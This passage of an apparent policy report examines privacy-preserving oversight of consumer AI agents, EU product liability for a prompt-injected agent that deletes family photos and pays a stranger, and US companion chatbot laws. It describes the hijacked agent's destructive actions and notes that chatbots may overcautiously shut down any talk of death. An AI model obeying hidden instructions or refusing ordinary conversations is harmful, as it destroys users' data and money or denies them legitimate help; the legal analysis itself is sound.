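Agent providers outside the DSA, and their users, could still invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011) and *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice rejected orders to filter all users' communications or files for copyright infringements, partly because of the users' rights to data protection and freedom of information. A law that made companies read everything an agent reads would face the same objection. It would be more likely to survive if it required companies to check only a few specified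 dangerous actions.

### Safeguards that only businesses get

Businesses have already won a better compromise than consumers. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company dropped the requirement within three months, after customers in finance, health care and law objected.

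Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets a business keep the logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of these logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends its findings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, except that OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert, but not the content behind it.

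Neither scheme covers people on consumer plans. Large customers' bargaining power explains part of this, since Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them. The design also relies on trained staff to investigate alerts, and households have no such staff. Adapting these ideas for private users requires deciding who receives the alert.

### Four ways to see less

Processing on the device is the most private arrangement. If both the model and the checking software run on the user's phone, the user's email need not go to any AI company. The software can still enforce limits, observe the agent and block actions, but the company cannot use an attack on one user to learn how to protect others, and it has no record to explain a loss. Running only the checking software on the phone protects privacy much less, because the text still goes to a model in the cloud.

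Sealed cloud processing tries to combine a powerful model with the privacy of a local one. It processes data in protected hardware that the company's staff cannot look into, and the user's device can verify which software is running there before sending anything. Apple has used this approach in its Private Cloud Compute since 2024. An automated checker inside the sealed system could still observe what the agent reads and intervene, for example by stopping a payment.

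Mistakes are harder to explain and repair when a human reviewer receives only an alert such as "suspected fraud, high severity". The reviewer cannot tell whether the alert is right, and could hardly make a credible report to the police. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are a difficulty because the company can change what the sealed software reports, so outsiders need some way to check each new version. For an appeal, the user could release the relevant part of the record, as OpenAI's business customers can.

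Aggregate statistics still let the company correct its product. A system like Clio could show that thousands of agents had started paying the same unfamiliar account, and the company could then block that account for everyone. But an analysis of past conversations cannot stop a payment in progress or explain to a particular victim how a loss happened. Because it removes small groups of conversations, it also leaves out an attack on a single family.

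Logs held by the user help most after something has gone wrong. The user could find out which email caused the deletion and give that part of the record to the company, a bank or a court. This preserves much of the accountability for the result, and a record-keeping rule such as the one in the US AI AGENT Act bill could support it. But a log can prevent harm only if a person or program reads it in time, and the user's copy must be stored where the agent cannot alter it.

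A combination would work better than any of these alone. A sealed checker could pause the agent and alert the user, who would hold the full record and decide whether to release it. The company would receive only enough statistics to recognise a campaign. It would lose routine human review and therefore most police referrals, including some that might save a life. That loss is easier to accept when the overseer's main task is to stop an agent from emptying its owner's bank account than when a company is trying to detect a planned murder.

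## The revised EU Product Liability Directive as pressure to supervise

A company that supervises its agents poorly may have to pay for the harm they do. In the EU, the main law governing this is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The Directive makes a company liable for defects that appear after release for as long as the company can still update the product, and companies can update nearly every consumer agent. It does not, however, create a duty to monitor an agent.

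### Software and its manufacturers

The old directive left it uncertain whether software was a product. Article 4(1) of the new one expressly includes software, and recital 13 adds that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. An agent available only through a website is therefore a product under the directive, although it probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so someone who follows an agent's bad advice may have a weaker claim than someone whose agent causes the damage directly.

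Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name or trademark. This covers the agent provider, even one that only puts its brand on another company's agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or any authorised representative in the EU.

Any natural person can claim, whether or not they are the company's customer. If the agent deleted an album that belonged to the user's sister, she could claim too.

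Article 15 prevents companies from excluding this liability by contract. A term like Google's, which makes users responsible for what Gemini does, could not block a claim for deleted files. The term may still matter for unwanted purchases, because the Directive does not cover every kind of loss.

### The photographs and the 900 euros

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. The old directive had no separate rule on data. Recital 24 excludes "pure economic loss", which is financial loss that does not result from any of those harms.

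The Directive therefore treats the two losses in the newsletter example differently. The agent destroyed the photographs, which are private data, whereas the payment only left the user poorer. Article 6(2) covers all material losses resulting from the destruction of data, but the deletion did not cause the payment; the newsletter caused both. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news article on the Directive, also puts lost money outside the Directive's scope.

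| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Family photographs that nobody can restore | Yes |
| 900 euros paid to a data recovery firm to restore them | Yes, as a cost of recovering data |
| 900 euros that the agent sent to a stranger | No, pure economic loss |
| Photographs that the user restores free of charge from a backup | Normally no, because there is no material loss |
| A freelance photographer's client pictures | No, professional data |
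| A laptop used for both work and private life, which the agent ruins | Yes, because only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| Private letters that the agent leaks | No, though data protection law may provide compensation |

Even the photographs may bring little compensation. Member states set the rules for calculating it, and a family archive has almost no market value. Its sentimental value is a non-material loss, which the manufacturer must compensate only as far as national law allows. The family could win its case and receive little more than the cost of the recovery firm's bill. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Directive drops the old 500-euro deductible for property damage, which does make small claims possible.

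### Who bears the lost money

The user has to look elsewhere for the 900 euros, and some banks have made clear they do not want to pay. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* that the bank blocks agents that try to log in with customers' credentials. Dimon also warned that customers who give a third-party agent access to their account are responsible for that decision, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026).

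Reports differ on how firm the warning was. ActuIA takes it to mean that the customer would bear the losses, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) reports only that responsibility "could shift". The warning was a remark to investors and does not determine who is legally liable.

PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports on a change to the bank's online agreement that took effect on 24 November. The agreement makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents and treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). A private person with no oversight duties under the EU's AI Act could therefore acquire such a duty through a contract with a bank.

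Such a term binds customers only as far as consumer law permits. 财联社 notes that no US federal law fully settles who pays when an agent causes a loss, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation. In the EU, a bank must generally refund a payment the customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The family could argue that they authorised the agent to pay small bills, not to send 900 euros to a stranger. The bank could reply that they had given the agent the power to pay, or that handing over their login details was grossly negligent. Both arguments are reasonable, and the courts have not yet settled the question.

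The user can also sue the agent provider for breach of contract or negligence under national law, which the Directive leaves intact. But they would not get the help with evidence that the Directive gives to people who have lost photographs.

### When an agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts judge this by the expectations of the public at large, not those of a particular customer. They consider the product's presentation, foreseeable uses, ability to learn, effects in combination with other products, and cybersecurity.

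Several of these points favour the family. A company cannot make a defective product safe by warning people about it, so it would not be enough for an agent provider to tell users to keep watching. Foreseeable use also includes some carelessness. Recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses, and a user's concentration can lapse in the same way after dozens of permission prompts in a day. Recital 32 states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

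The agent provider's best reply is that nobody has made an agent that reliably resists hidden instructions, so the public is not entitled to expect one. A court might accept that. The family would do better to argue that the agent should not have been able to permanently delete an entire archive without asking, since the provider could easily have had it move the files to a holding folder instead.

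The provider could also try the development risk defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would fail here because the danger of hidden instructions is well known, even if nobody could have fixed the defect.

### Control after the sale

Traditionally, a manufacturer has had no liability for a defect that arose after the product left its hands. Article 11(1)(c) keeps this defence, but under Article 11(2) a manufacturer loses it if the defect comes from something it still controls. The article lists four such sources:

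- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

Under Article 4(5)(b), a manufacturer has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", either itself or through somebody else. It need not have sent an update or be able to see what the agent is doing. A company that runs an agent on its own servers has this ability as long as the service exists, and so does a company whose installed app can download new versions.

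Control also affects the standard of safety. Under Article 7(2)(e), a court considers when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than its release. Suppose a company releases an agent in 2027, keeps the ability to update it, and the agent deletes somebody's files in 2029. The company cannot insist that the court judge the agent by what people expected in 2027. (A company can still improve its product without admitting that the old version was defective, because Article 7(3) rules out that inference when it rests on the improvement alone.)

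The Directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades" (recital 51). No authority can use it to order a company to repair its agent, and a company that leaves a dangerous agent unrepaired owes nothing under the Directive until somebody suffers damage. If somebody does, however, Article 11(2) prevents the company from defending itself on the ground that the agent was safe when it was new.

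Suppose an agent withstands every known attack when it goes on sale in February 2027. In June, researchers publish a new way of hiding instructions, and the provider does nothing. In September, an attacker uses the method to delete a family's photographs. The provider controlled the agent throughout, so it cannot argue that the defect arose after February. It also cannot rely on the development risk defence, which takes account of knowledge throughout the period of control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the provider would not be excused because none of its employees had read the research. Liability for attacks discovered after sale is probably the Directive's strongest incentive to supervise agents, though it encourages companies to follow security research more than to monitor each user's agent.

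The attacker's involvement does not reduce the provider's liability to the family, but the family's own fault can reduce or even eliminate it, for instance if they negligently failed to install a fix. With a cloud agent they have nothing to install, so the provider would have to show some other fault, such as that they approved the deletion without reading the prompt. A court would then have to decide whether that was negligence or inattention that the provider should have designed for.

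### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. A private person often could not do this without the company's records, so Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. The company can also request evidence, which could include some of the user's mail in a case about an inbox agent.

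Article 10 then sets out several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and an agent that deletes a photo archive while tidying a mailbox is arguably a similar case.

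A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

These rules give companies reasons both to keep logs and to delete them. A company has to disclose only what it has, so one that deletes its logs every night has little to hand over. But without logs, it will struggle to rebut a presumption or to show that the user told the agent to delete the data. If another law requires the product to record its operation and the product cannot do so, the court presumes a defect.

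### Models reached through an interface

When an agent provider rents its model from another company, the user may be able to sue both companies. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer agreed to include it. The user can demand full compensation from either company, and the two can then divide the cost between themselves.

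A model that the agent reaches through an API could be a component either as software or as a related service. The Directive covers software even when a company supplies it as an online service. The model also fits the definition of a related service, because it is a digital service without which the agent cannot work, and Article 4(4) includes related services among components. The classification makes no difference to the agent provider, since it chose the model and is responsible for it in both cases.

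The model provider might prefer the second classification. Article 8 names component manufacturers as liable but does not separately name providers of related services, so the model provider could claim to be merely a service provider. That argument is weak, because the same company developed the software that produces the service. A better defence is Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component's maker if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. If the agent provider let the model delete files without confirmation, the model provider can fairly blame that decision.

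The situation changes when users choose the model themselves. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. A user who connects a hosted model to OpenClaw may therefore have a claim only against the model provider, and only if the model itself is defective.

### When a host platform is liable

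A platform company is a manufacturer if it builds the agent into its own operating system or browser. It can also be liable for another company's agent that it presents as part of its product. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download from a third party's website. The television's maker and the app's maker are both liable for defects in the app. The same reasoning should apply to a phone advertised as including a particular assistant.

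An operating system is also a product. If a fault in its sandbox let an agent reach photographs the user had put off limits, the user could sue the operating system's maker.

App stores face a much lower risk of liability. Under Article 8(4), a store that lets consumers buy from traders is liable only if it gives the average consumer the impression that it supplies the product itself or controls the trader. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. Stores therefore have a reason to know who their sellers are but hardly any reason to monitor the agents.

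### From liability to supervision

Having to pay for the damage agents cause gives companies some reason to supervise them, but does not guarantee that they will. A provider that is liable for defects arising after release needs to learn about them, and its own monitoring is a much cheaper way to do that than waiting for lawsuits. Since it cannot exclude its liability by contract or escape it by blaming the attacker, prevention is one of the few ways to reduce what it pays.

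A provider owes compensation for harm from a defect however carefully it supervised the agent, so it has a reason to reduce damage by the cheapest means available, which may not be monitoring. It could remove the agent's ability to delete files permanently, which might protect photographs better than any monitoring but would be less convenient for users. It could also buy insurance, or decide that paying a few claims a year is cheaper than employing a monitoring team.

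The Directive's exclusion of financial loss considerably weakens the pressure on providers. Suppose the newsletter reaches 100,000 users, and each loses 900 euros and spends another 300 euros on recovering photographs. The total loss is 120 million euros, but the provider could be liable under the Directive for at most 30 million, if every victim claims. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions, but many people will not bother to claim 300 euros. A provider that considered only the Directive would invest in protecting files and leave banks to protect payments, which many users care about more.

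Compensation also arrives months or years after the loss. It may lead a company to supervise its agents better in future, but it doesn't require anyone to intervene while an agent is still acting for a particular user.

### Giving up control

Because the ability to update an agent counts as control, a company might try to reduce its liability by giving up that ability. If it sold the agent as a finished program that it could not update, it could again argue that a defect arose after the sale. The Directive therefore appears to reward the worst outcome for an overseer, in which the user has an agent that nobody can repair.

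Companies gain little by giving up control of most consumer agents. A company that runs an agent on its own servers is able to change it, and promising not to would make no difference, since the definition of control depends on what the company can do. Giving up control also does not remove liability for defects that existed on the day of sale, which will usually include a vulnerability to hidden instructions. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require security updates for most installed products anyway. The incentive to give up control is therefore greatest for small firms selling programs that run entirely on the user's computer.

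Under the directive's definition of control, a company that can update an agent has control even if it collects no information about how the agent behaves. A company can therefore adopt sealed processing and user-held logs, which protect privacy, without affecting whether it has control.

The exclusion of free and open-source software is a larger gap. Article 2(2) excludes such software if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. This is reasonable, because few volunteers would publish code if liability for a stranger's lost data could bankrupt them. The exclusion does not protect a company that builds the code into a commercial product, or one that supplies the software for a price or in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability.

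The Directive's exemption for free and open-source software supplied non-commercially means that someone who runs a free agent and an open-weight model at home may have nobody to sue. This is also the arrangement in which no company can watch or stop the agent. It is less clear whether a large company is acting commercially when it gives away a model to attract business. The lack of a price does not settle this, because the Directive covers commercial products that are free.

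### Which products the Directive covers on 9 December 2026

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The published text originally had "after 9 December", but the old directive continued to apply only to products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product that went on sale that day. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) classed this as an obvious error in all language versions, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed it in May.

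Agents already on the EU market therefore start out under the old rules, which are unclear about software, give no separate right to compensation for data and allow a full defence for later defects. They may come under the new rules if their manufacturer substantially modifies them. Under recital 40, a product modified in this way counts as newly available from that moment, even if the change comes through an update or an AI system's continuous learning. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

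An inbox agent that gains the power to make payments in January 2027 would probably qualify, but a routine security fix would not. Replacing the model is harder to classify, because the provider can say it always expected to do so. It is also unclear when a company places a cloud agent on the market. The provider may point to the launch in 2026, while someone who first subscribes in 2027 may argue they received a new product. Courts will have to decide, though the question will matter less each year as providers rebuild their agents.

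The Directive also depends on national laws to implement it, and not every member state is ready. Januschewsky reports that Austria's consultation on a new product liability act ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, a victim cannot enforce the Directive directly against a company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

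### The dispute over an AI liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

After the AI intrusions of summer 2026, some members of the European Parliament called for a new attempt at AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October that split the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the earlier proposal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and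 wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, counts the German conservative Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law, so the centre-right is not united on this.

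The revised Product Liability Directive already covers a defective agent that burns down a house, so Van Sparrentak's charger is not the best example. Her point about testing is stronger, because the Directive does not cover a model that has never been on the market or in service. The weakness in Kokalari's answer is that the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation, so it cannot replace a liability law.

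Private users of agents would benefit most from the addition of compensation for stolen money. The 2022 proposal would have done little to provide it. It left national law to decide which losses count, its evidence disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, and the family would still have had to prove that the agent provider was at fault.

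## Companion chatbot laws that put duties on the operator

Liability law makes a company pay after somebody has been harmed. Several US states also require companies to meet certain duties while private individuals are using their products. These laws cover companion chatbots, AI systems that can serve as a friend or confidant. They put the duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users, and do not rely on a deployer. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines a user as a person who uses an AI companion "for personal use", the kind of use that leaves an AI system without a deployer in the EU. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states with such laws by June 2026.

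### The first laws in New York and California

New York passed its law in May 2025, and it took effect that November. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. A companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do rather than what the company sells it for. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that cannot discuss topics unrelated to the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

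New York defines a companion more narrowly than California does, as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. All three features are required. New York's definition of an operator is broader, since it includes the affiliates and owners of the company that provides the companion.

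New York operators must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. California operators must tell adults this only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always tell the user this, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

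Both states require a crisis protocol. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces New York's rule that a companion must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write and refer those users to a crisis service. In California, an operator may not let its chatbot engage with anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content that includes such referrals. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it made and how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, without including personal information.

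In California, a person injured by a violation of the state's companion chatbot law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year of violations, regardless of how many users the companion has.

### The laws of 2026

California expanded its protection of minors in September 2026 with SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children.

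An app will usually get the user's age from the host platform. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that another California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. The operator of a website has to find out the user's age some other way. The attorney general's proposed rules would allow facial analysis or an identity document, but would not let an operator rely on the user's word alone.

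An operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases or substantially changes a chatbot, and take reasonable measures against those risks. The default settings limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with a limited exception for memory from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest or flattering the child excessively.

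If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The statute lets the operator choose between these, although *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a duty to alert parents. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

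Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Unlike New York's daily fine, this penalty grows with the number of children affected, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost the operator up to $50 million.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, but most of the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. For those six months, neither statute will require a California operator to remind a child to take a break.

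New York added its own ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors on 28 October 2026. The ban covers 12 categories, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Providers must offer more than one way to check a user's age, at least one without government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). A chatbot can also be shut down for a violation, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

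The table compares four of the laws that states enacted in 2026.

| Law | Main duties | Starts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Age checks; for chatbots open to children, risk assessments, time limits, a crisis protocol and audits | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors; injured children and their parents |
| New York, Article 48 | No unsafe companion features for minors; age checks | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
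| Oregon, SB 1546 | Crisis protocol; reminders every three hours for minors | 1 January 2027 | Injured users |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Crisis protocol that includes eating disorders; reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors; no manipulative engagement techniques with minors | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and injured users, through consumer protection law |

The other states mostly impose variations of the same duties. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska require them only for minors. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the crisis protocol to threats against other people. WashU Law lists 1 July 2027 as the start date for the Idaho and Nebraska laws. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

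### Congress and the attempt to override state laws

The federal government has threatened these laws more than it has replaced them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the task force was to argue that such laws interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous AI rules.

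An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one called for federal legislation that would leave state protections for children in place. That exception would cover most of Adam's Law but do less for New York's reminders for adults.

Congress has its own chatbot bills. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. A year later, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. For now, operators must follow state laws, and a company that wants to offer one product nationwide will probably adopt the strictest version of each rule.

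### A timer or a reader

A company can perform some of these duties without knowing anything about a conversation. It needs only a timer to remind a user every three hours or to end a child's session after one hour. Nor does it need to know about the conversation to switch off memory, warn parents that a product may not suit their children, or publish its crisis protocol. An authority can easily check compliance with these duties by opening an account and waiting.

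Detecting suicidal intent requires a person or a program to read what the user writes, which reduces the user's privacy. CalMatters (2025) described SB 243 as requiring companies to monitor chats. To comply with bans on what a chatbot may tell a child, a company can train the model to avoid flattery, but it will probably also have to check the model's answers. The effect of age checks on privacy depends on the method. An age bracket from the operating system reveals much less than software that guesses a user's age from their conversations.

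Reading conversations also produces errors. Suppose an operator has a million users, 1,000 of whom express suicidal intent in a given week, and its software detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else. It then flags 900 people who need help and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 who do not need help, so only about one alert in 12 is right. These false alarms do little damage if the response is a message with a hotline number, but they could do a lot if it is a call to the parents. California sensibly reserves parental alerts for credible and imminent threats, but an operator will need a second, closer look at the conversation to identify those.

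There is little evidence so far that any of these safeguards work. Users could start to overlook reminders, just as programmers in Anthropic's experiment reviewed permission prompts less carefully after seeing dozens of them. A lonely user may also know that the companion is software and talk to it for that reason. A time limit does not depend on the user's attention, but a child can move to another operator's chatbot when the two hours are up.

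The California reports due from 2027 will give the number of referrals, but a rise could mean better detection, more distress or more false alarms, and the number won't show whether anyone called the hotline. The audits under Adam's Law should be more useful, because auditors must describe the tests the operator used to check whether its safeguards work. But the first audits are not due until 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Many companies that specialise in companion chatbots are presumably below that limit.

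### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important court ruling on companion chatbots came from a case that began before any of these laws existed. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the two founders of Character Technologies. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) summarises the court record.

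The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims and that the app was not a product, so product liability law did not apply. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in an app and providing services does not make a company responsible for it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims against Google. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from its defects, such as the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools, and not from ideas expressed in it.

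This decision was about whether the case could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on 15 October, so no court decided whether the app had caused her son's death. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits.

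The bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on damages. An operator without money may be unable to compensate the next family, though it can still put a timer in its app.

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen. State governments have become the main plaintiffs. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Levy reports that eight states sued it in October for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults. These suits rely on general consumer protection law, which applied to chatbots before states wrote rules specifically for them.

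### Free speech and overcautious chatbots

According to ArcaMax, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2025 that SB 243 was too broad and would invite First Amendment lawsuits. Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its ideas partly answers this objection. A time limit or a reporting tool works the same way whatever the chatbot says, and American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make companies disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is not human.

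New York's 2026 law is harder to defend because it restricts content. The banned features on Fox Rothschild's list include flattery and answers framed as the AI's personal opinions. The state can answer that it is protecting children, and the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025. But in 2011 the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a flattering chatbot seems closer to a violent game than to pornography. If a court eventually decides that a chatbot's output is speech, this part of the law will be at serious risk of being struck down.

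Another objection is that operators will protect themselves by offering less. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned while opposing California's 2025 bills that companies would stop offering chatbots to minors. Adam's Law does encourage this, because it exempts operators that keep children out from nearly every duty other than checking ages and explaining how they do so. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025.

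Whether this is a loss depends on the product. Few children need a simulated romantic partner, but many use a general assistant for homework. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying it keeps useful tools available to young people, though OpenAI can also afford age checks and audits more easily than a small competitor. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called an earlier version of the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it.

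Operators may also become too cautious about what their chatbots discuss. A company that can be sued for missing a suicidal user, but seldom for a false alarm, has a reason to end every conversation about death, even one with a widow who wants to talk about her husband. The statutes require a referral but let the chatbot keep talking afterward, and Adam's Law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The risk of overcaution therefore comes more from fear of lawsuits than from the text of the laws.

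### Which assistants count as companions

In California, an agent that books trips and pays bills may count as a companion chatbot even if it wasn't designed for companionship. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it covers systems that can remember past conversations and meet social needs when a user asks them to. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argues that even a business tool could qualify if people can also use it for companionship. Another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, reads the law as exempting bots that focus on transactions or utility.

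The exemption covers a bot "used only" for the listed purposes, which supports the broader reading. A program that only files email should be exempt. A personal agent such as Muse or Claude Duet can both organise a funeral and discuss the user's grief, so its operator would be unwise to assume that it falls outside the law.

In New York, the same agent is probably exempt from the 2025 law if its maker designs and markets it mainly to save people time. The law also covers only agents that ask unprompted questions about emotions. An agent that notices an angry email and asks how its owner is feeling might meet that condition, but one that only reports a cancelled flight does not.

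### What carries over to an agent that acts

Even when these laws cover an agent, most of their duties do little about its actions. Suppose California's laws had applied to the inbox agent that deleted the family photographs and paid a stranger 900 euros. The duties to disclose that the agent is AI and to respond to suicidal thoughts would not have helped, because its owner knew it was AI and had expressed no such thoughts. A reminder to take a break after three hours would also have been pointless, since the owner was at work and the agent was acting on its own.

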